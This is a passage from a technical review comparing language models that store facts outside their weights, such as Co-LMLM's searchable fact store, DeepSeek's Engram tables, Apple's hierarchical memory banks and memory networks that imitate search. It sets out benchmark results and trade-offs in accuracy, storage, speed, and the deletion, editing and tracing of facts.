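| FactScore | 33.3 | 17.5 |

The larger model did better on TriviaQA and T-REx, which include many well-known facts that appear often in a large corpus, but the store did much better on obscure facts. This agrees with the earlier evidence on which facts weights lose and suggests that a store is most useful for rare facts.

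Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of Co-LMLM's answers on PopQA and found 45 errors. In 32 of them, the network searched at the right point but did not retrieve the answer. In 12, it never searched for what the question asked. It misused a correctly retrieved fact only once, so it uses retrieved facts well and most of its errors come from search.

Some searches failed because the question was ambiguous. When asked who wrote *Rage*, the network retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book with that title, but the expected answer was Jonathan Kellerman. Other searches were simply wrong. For a question about the director of a film called *The Photo*, the network retrieved a cinematographer and a photographic magazine. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *Mary's Ankle*, it looked up the film's year, genre and director, but not its writer.

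Forcing a lookup before every answer raised the TriviaQA score from 36.9% to 43.3% and the SimpleQA Verified score from 21.7% to 27.6%. On PopQA, it corrected 101 wrong answers but made 63 correct answers wrong, so the network also needs a way to determine when to skip the lookup.

These tests mostly cover the kind of facts found in Wikipedia, such as names, dates and places. They do not show whether a network could also keep a legal argument or the steps of a chemical process in a store of short phrases.

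### Retrieved passages instead of pasted facts

An ordinary language model can get some of the same benefit, without special training, by reading retrieved passages. Feldman and colleagues gave several models with 360 million weights each the four best-matching 100-word Wikipedia passages for each question.

| Network | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA Verified | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 with passages | 52.2 | 36.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 |
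| Co-LMLM with its store | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM with its store and passages | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 | 86.5 |

Retrieved passages worked better than Co-LMLM's store on TriviaQA and far better on T-REx, probably because T-REx's sentences come from Wikipedia and the search can find them almost word for word. Co-LMLM did better on the two tests of obscure facts, where combining both methods gave the best scores. SmolLM2 had the advantage of much more training text, but an ordinary network trained on the same web pages as Co-LMLM still scored 42.5% on TriviaQA with passages, which is better than Co-LMLM's store alone.

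Pretraining a network to use a store is therefore not clearly more accurate than giving an ordinary network retrieved passages. But it adds only a few words to the context for each fact, whereas the passages add 400 words for each question, and it gives developers more control over which facts the network uses.

### Deleting and editing facts

A developer may have to remove a fact because it is private, wrong or out of date. Removing it from an ordinary network's weights without damaging related knowledge is hard. If a model retrieves passages, deleting one is easy, but the model's weights may still store the fact. A limited memory model should lose a fact as soon as the fact's entry is deleted.

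Both teams tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. The network first learns about all the authors and then has to forget 5% of the material. A statistical test compares it with a network that never saw that material, and a p-value above 0.05 means the test found no significant difference between the two. A second score, model utility, measures how well the network still answers other questions.

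Zhao and colleagues tested forgetting in a Llama model with 1 billion weights, which they had trained to use a database. Deleting the database entries passed the test, with a p-value of 0.31, and left the model with a utility of 0.55. The strongest rival, a training method called NPO, also passed, with a p-value of 0.14, but its utility was 0.45. An ordinary model had a utility of 0.60 before any forgetting. Small differences in utility mean little, because part of the score depends on probabilities that the two kinds of model calculate over different tokens. Feldman and colleagues repeated the experiment with Co-LMLM, which also passed by deletion alone and kept its utility.

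Zhao and colleagues also tested editing by changing facts in the database and asking questions that required several linked facts, some of them altered. The network, which has 382 million weights, answered 69.6% correctly, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier editing method, which used a model with 7 billion weights. The database was the benchmark's own list of correct facts, so the test did not include the errors found in an automatically built store.

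Real deletion requests would be harder to carry out. In TOFU, each invented fact has a known place in the store, while a fact about a real person may appear in many entries taken from different documents. Each Co-LMLM entry refers to its source, so it is simple to remove everything from one document, but removing one fact everywhere requires finding all its wordings. Deleting entries also cannot remove facts that reached the weights because the marking model missed them.

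### Attempts at larger scale

Nobody appears to have trained a limited memory model from scratch with billions of weights. The largest covered here have fewer than 400 million weights, and Feldman and colleagues leave larger training runs to future work. They expect their annotation method to handle hundreds of billions of tokens at a modest cost, but SmolLM2-1.7B was trained on 11 trillion tokens. At one fact for every 46 tokens of web text, that corpus would produce about 240 billion entries. Their vectors would take up around 23 terabytes even at 96 bytes each, the vector size in Co-LMLM's largest store, although removing repeated facts would reduce this.

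*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) also keeps facts out of the weights, by replacing the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text, so the network never has a name to attach a fact to. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and any supporting passages, then puts them back in the answer. The network therefore has to rely on the evidence it is given for facts about the people, places and events in the question.

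*KARLA* (2026) trains an existing model to write queries to a knowledge base, again leaving the returned facts out of the loss. In 10% of the training queries, a failure signal replaces the result, which teaches the model to fall back on its weights when the knowledge base has no answer. This makes the system more useful when the knowledge base is incomplete, but it offers less control than a limited memory model, because the model may still supply a fact that someone has deleted from the knowledge base.

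## Can tables of learned vectors do the work of searchable text?

Co-LMLM searches with trained vectors but retrieves a short piece of text. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 keep the low-compute lookup but replace the text with something learned in training, either a vector or a block of weights. Product-key memory had already put a large table of trained entries inside a network in 2019, and *Memory Layers at Scale* (Berges and colleagues, 2024) added such tables to some of a network's layers and improved its scores on factual questions.

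The entries these systems fetch are trained weights, so they are still parametric memory, and people can't read them. If such a table works as well as a searchable corpus, that counts partly against corpus retrieval, because it suggests that much of the benefit comes from a lookup that takes little compute rather than from having the text. But these tables also support the idea that a model can keep knowledge outside the weights it uses to compute every token.

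### A vector for the last few words

Most of the largest models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are idle. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a January paper from DeepSeek and Peking University, proposes turning some of the idle weights into a lookup table called Engram. It argues that ordinary networks waste computation on recognizing fixed phrases, and cites an experiment that decoded a network's internal vector for the last word of "Diana, Princess of Wales" at each layer. The vector stood for a country in the first two layers, a title in the fourth, and Diana only in the sixth.

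Engram looks the phrase up instead:

1. The program converts the latest tokens to a standard form, so that "Apple" and "apple" count as the same.
2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three. If each word is one token, at "Wales" these are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
3. Eight hash functions, which are formulas that turn any phrase into a row number, pick eight rows for each phrase. Two unrelated phrases may share a row under one function, but they rarely share all eight.
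4. The program joins the vectors from these rows. The network multiplies the result by a gate between 0 and 1 and adds it to its own vector for the current position.

The gate is

α = σ(h · k / √d), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here h is the network's vector, k is a vector computed from the fetched entry, and d is their length. If the part in brackets is 2, the gate is 0.88 and most of the entry passes through, but if it is −2, the gate is only 0.12. So when a passage is about chocolate bars, the network can mostly ignore an entry for "Milky Way" that reflects astronomy.

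The ∞-gram model returns a next token, while Engram matches at most three tokens and returns a learned vector representing the phrase the network has just processed. These vectors are ordinary weights, trained along with the rest of the network.

Cheng and colleagues then tested how to divide a fixed number of weights between experts and table. They trained several versions of networks with about 5.7 billion and 9.9 billion weights, keeping the computation per token constant. The best networks had 20% to 25% of their idle weights in the table. At the larger size, this lowered the loss from 1.7248 to 1.7109, and the perplexity from 5.61 to 5.53. Networks with 60% of their idle weights in the table did about as well as networks with no table, and beyond that point, having fewer experts hurt more than the larger table helped.

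The main comparison used two networks, each with 26.7 billion weights and trained on 262 billion tokens. One had 72 experts to choose from in each layer, and the other had 55 and a table of 5.7 billion weights. A third network had the same 55 experts and a table of 18.5 billion weights. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Experts only, 26.7 billion weights | With table, 26.7 billion | With larger table, 39.5 billion |
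|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |

These results reverse the pattern that kNN-LM showed. The table of equal total size lowered perplexity on the Pile by only about 1%, from 7.10 to 7.03, but it raised scores on most tasks by two to five points. It helped least on PopQA, where many questions concern obscure subjects, and most on puzzles. So the table seems to help mainly by sparing the network from having to recognize common names and phrases, which leaves more layers for everything else, rather than by storing rare facts. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that the fifth layer of the network with the table most resembled roughly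 the twelfth layer of the network without it. Co-LMLM had shown no sign that moving facts out of the weights improves other abilities, but its networks were about 70 times smaller.

When the researchers switched off the table in the finished network, the network kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. They conclude that the network keeps its facts mainly in the table. The drop probably overstates how much the table holds. Without the table, the network scored about 15% on TriviaQA, while a plain network with 4.1 billion weights and neither table nor extra experts scored 33.0%. The rest of the network had trained with the table throughout, so removing it probably also disrupted the network's handling of names that its other weights stored some information about.

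### A block of weights for a topic

*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, which Apple researchers first presented in October 2025, describes a system that makes one lookup per question. The lookup fetches a block of weights chosen by topic, about a tenth of the size of the network, and the system adds this block to the network temporarily.

The team sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters of similar documents, split each cluster into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this twice more. Each cluster at the levels in use has its own block of weights. A small network turns each question into a vector, and the program follows the closest cluster at each level down the tree, which takes only 64 comparisons. It then widens the core network's feed-forward layers by adding the blocks for those clusters, which stay in place while the network answers. Earlier research suggests that transformers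 keep most of their facts in these layers.

An ordinary network loses rare facts during training because every document adjusts every weight, and later documents can overwrite what an earlier one taught. In the bank, a document adjusts only the blocks for its own topic. A block at the third level trains on about one document in 4,096, all on similar subjects, so fewer unrelated updates disturb it.

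The team also trained a fixed block of the same size, which the network uses for every question, to separate the effects of fetching the right block and of having more weights. The table gives average scores on six tests that need mostly common knowledge and seven that need more specific knowledge, along with perplexity on Wikipedia.

| Core network and bank | Block | Common knowledge | Specific knowledge | Perplexity |
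|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million weights, bank of 12.7 billion | none | 52.3 | 40.9 | 13.9 |
| | fixed | 55.5 | 41.8 | 13.8 |
| | fetched | 56.1 | 45.9 | 12.4 |
| 1.4 billion weights, bank of 21.1 billion | none | 61.2 | 49.7 | 10.8 |
| | fixed | 64.4 | 51.3 | 11.0 |
| | fetched | 64.5 | 54.9 | 10.2 |

Fetching a suitable block instead of the fixed one added about four points on specific knowledge and less than one on common knowledge. Some of the tests counted as specific knowledge, such as HellaSwag, depend little on facts, so the four-point average probably understates the gain on facts.

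A narrower test measured recall of the atomic numbers of the chemical elements. On the fifth of the elements mentioned least in the training text, the core network with 1.4 billion weights was right 17% of the time without its bank and 83% with it. Adding newly trained memories also improved finished models from other companies, but less when the model already did well. Across all the elements, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights went from 1.7% to 49.2%, while Meta's Llama 3.2 with 1 billion stayed at 96.6%.

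The team also compared the bank with retrieved text. In this test, the 1.4-billion-weight network's specific-knowledge score fell slightly, from 46.9 to 46.1, with passages from the web corpus used to train the bank. Wikipedia passages raised the score to 49.2, and the bank raised it to 52.4. The comparison puts text retrieval at a disadvantage, because the networks had not been trained to follow instructions or use passages, and a raw web crawl is a poor source of passages. The 410-million-weight network did better with both methods than with either alone, scoring 41.6 with Wikipedia passages, 44.5 with the bank and 45.7 with both.

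### A table copied from a larger model

Training a big table takes a lot of computation, since every entry adds weights to adjust. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) avoid most of this work by filling the table from an existing model. They took the million most frequent phrases of two, three and four tokens, ran a large model on each phrase by itself, and stored its internal vector for the last token. The smaller network trains with this table frozen. At each position it fetches the entry for the longest matching phrase. To use these entries, it learns only how to convert them into its own representation and how much weight to give them. Where no phrase matches, it uses its own small Engram table.

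Extracting three million entries from Qwen3.5-35B, a model with 35 billion weights, took about three hours on one GPU. The table gives average scores on nine tests, mostly of common sense and reading.

| Network | 0.92 billion trainable weights | 2.8 billion trainable weights |
|---|---|---|
| Experts only | 45.62 | 51.95 |
| With Engram | 45.03 | 52.43 |
| With vectors from Qwen3.5-35B | 46.98 | 53.86 |

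This is also an outside test of Engram, with less favourable results than DeepSeek's own. Engram did slightly worse than experts alone at the smaller size and slightly better at the larger one. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suspect that too many phrases shared rows in the smaller table.

Copied vectors improve performance with the same number of trainable weights, but the frozen table holds another 12.3 billion numbers, more than four times the number of trainable weights in the larger network. The gain also depends on which model the vectors come from. Vectors from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, raised the smaller network's average only to 45.83, apparently because that model gave many different phrases nearly the same vector.

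The researchers did not compare their method with distillation, the usual way to transfer knowledge, in which a small network learns to match a large one's predictions. They estimate that running the large model on every training token would add about five times the compute needed to train the small network. None of their nine tests covers obscure facts. Any knowledge the table supplies came from the larger model's weights, so copying it saves training but cannot add anything the larger model did not learn.

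### Imitating a search

*MLP Memory* and *Memory Decoder* each train a network to reproduce kNN-LM's recorded votes, so that the network's weights replace the search. When the votes are recorded, the search skips each position's own entry because it contains the actual next token. In *MLP Memory*, the trained network takes the main network's internal vector as input. Its loss is 0.4 times the mismatch with the recorded vote plus 0.6 times the usual loss on the actual next token.

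On five sets of questions, the one-billion-weight memory beat both alternatives on average. All three methods used the same copy of Wikipedia.

| Method | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 32.81 | 32.12 |
| With kNN-LM | 33.16 | 32.57 |
| With five retrieved passages | 32.94 | 33.38 |
| With MLP Memory | 35.38 | 36.06 |

Retrieved passages did worse than the memory on average but better on some benchmarks. They raised Mistral's score on HotpotQA from 20.96 to 29.77, while the memory raised it to 24.14, and they also did better on TriviaQA with Llama 2. The retrieval baseline was also weak. Its passages lowered Llama 2's score on Natural Questions from 23.18 to 14.60, whereas Shao and colleagues had raised the same model's score by eight points with Wikipedia passages. A better retrieval system might well have closed the average gap.

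In *Memory Decoder at Scale*, Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained "memory" networks of up to 6.9 billion weights to imitate search over a corpus of 207 billion tokens. Their best-known result pairs the largest memory with a Pythia model of 410 million weights. The pair averaged 37.34 on 17 tests, against 37.24 for the 12-billion-weight Pythia, with 39% fewer weights in total. But the memory started as a fully trained Pythia with 6.9 billion weights, which scores 36.30 alone. It was then trained to imitate the search on as many additional tokens as a Pythia is normally trained on. That training and the addition of the small model raised the score by only about one point.

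Better evidence for the imitation comes from specialist subjects. The team compared a memory of 1.7 billion weights with a second network of the same size that had simply trained on the same text, mixing each into the same frozen model. On a biology benchmark, the model scored 5.39 alone, 13.00 with the second network and 23.21 with the memory. On Chinese law, the scores were 26.86, 29.10 and 30.78 in the same order. The biology memory had trained on material from the same collection as the test, which probably enlarged its gain. For the 14-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the average score over biology, law and finance was 27.90 alone, 31.63 with retrieved passages and 37.89 with the memories. The main results do not include kNN-LM itself.

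The biology memory imitates the search closely but not exactly. On 1,024 contexts from its own training text, its most probable token matched the search's in 87% of cases, and on average 8% of its probability was on the wrong tokens. Most errors came where the neighbours disagreed. The match would presumably be worse on new contexts. The finished network also returns only probabilities, without the stored sentences that produced them.

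### Text or vectors

Learned tables need far less storage and time than searchable text. The MLP Memory team puts a kNN-LM datastore for 5 billion tokens at 40 terabytes and its own memory at 4 gigabytes. Apple's larger bank takes 42 gigabytes, against 70 terabytes for the web corpus prepared for retrieval. Engram's row numbers depend only on the tokens, so the program can start fetching entries from ordinary memory before the network needs them. A table of 100 billion weights slowed a network with 8 billion weights by only 2.8%, whereas an ∞-gram search takes several times as long as writing a token. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes further reducing the resources needed by keeping the table in a pool of memory outside the GPUs. Lu and colleagues found that a 7-billion-weight model took 32 milliseconds to produce its first token, 45 with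 their learned memories, 130 with kNN-LM and 135 with retrieved passages.

Learned tables take up less space than text largely because, like any other weights, they keep only some of the information they were trained on. Apple's bank of 21.1 billion weights takes up 5 to 9 gigabytes at 2 to 3.6 bits per weight, while the 4.3 trillion tokens behind it take up about 8.6 terabytes, roughly a thousand times as much. The loss shows on rare facts. Engram's largest network, with 39.5 billion weights, answered 21.2% of PopQA correctly, while Co-LMLM, with 360 million weights and a store of text, correctly answered about half of the questions on PopQA's most obscure subjects. The two tests may use different scoring rules, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

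Indexing text takes little computation, but preparing an imitating network takes much more, because the team must first run every search that the network will later replace. For the 207-billion-token corpus, the recorded votes take up about 400 bytes per token, or 83 terabytes. That is nearly as much as RETRO's whole database, though the team needed the votes only during training. MLP Memory also works with only one main network, because it reads that network's internal vectors. Lu and colleagues left it out of their tests on Llama 3.1 because rebuilding its datastore for that model exceeded their storage budget.

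Text has its clearest advantage in editing. A developer can delete a sentence from a corpus without changing anything else, but a fact in a learned table has no entry of its own. Apple's blocks at least belong to known topics. When the team cut off access to the best-matching sixteenth of the bank, accuracy on atomic numbers fell from 70% to 20%, which suggests that an owner could withhold a subject. But a block at the third level holds what training took from about 780,000 documents, so removing one to delete a fact would delete much else too. In Engram, changing a row also affects every other phrase that shares it.

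Tracing a claim to its source is harder still. Co-LMLM stores a reference to the source document with each fact, and a suffix array can be used to find the exact passage. Apple's system allows tracing only to the cluster. *Memory Decoder at Scale* describes its memory as more traceable to its training data because the biology memory could continue a training example word for word in 49.7% of cases, against 42.4% for the ordinarily trained network. That shows the text is in the weights, but not which document a given answer came from. Such word-for-word recall would also be a drawback if the text were private.

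Adding a fact to a corpus takes only a new document, but adding one to most of these tables takes training. Memory Grafting is a partial exception. Cheng, Guan and colleagues suggest extending its table with entries from newer models, but they have not tested this, and some model would still have to learn the fact first. Lu and colleagues avoid the training by putting facts that change in their separate store. When the small network that weighs the learned memories also set the store's weight, the store added about one point to question-answering scores, because the network had trained with the store empty or nearly empty and had learned to give it little weight. When the program instead checked the store separately and copied in any answer that passed a reliability test, the same entries added about eight points. Adding the 200 new facts made only one of 400 previously correct answers wrong.
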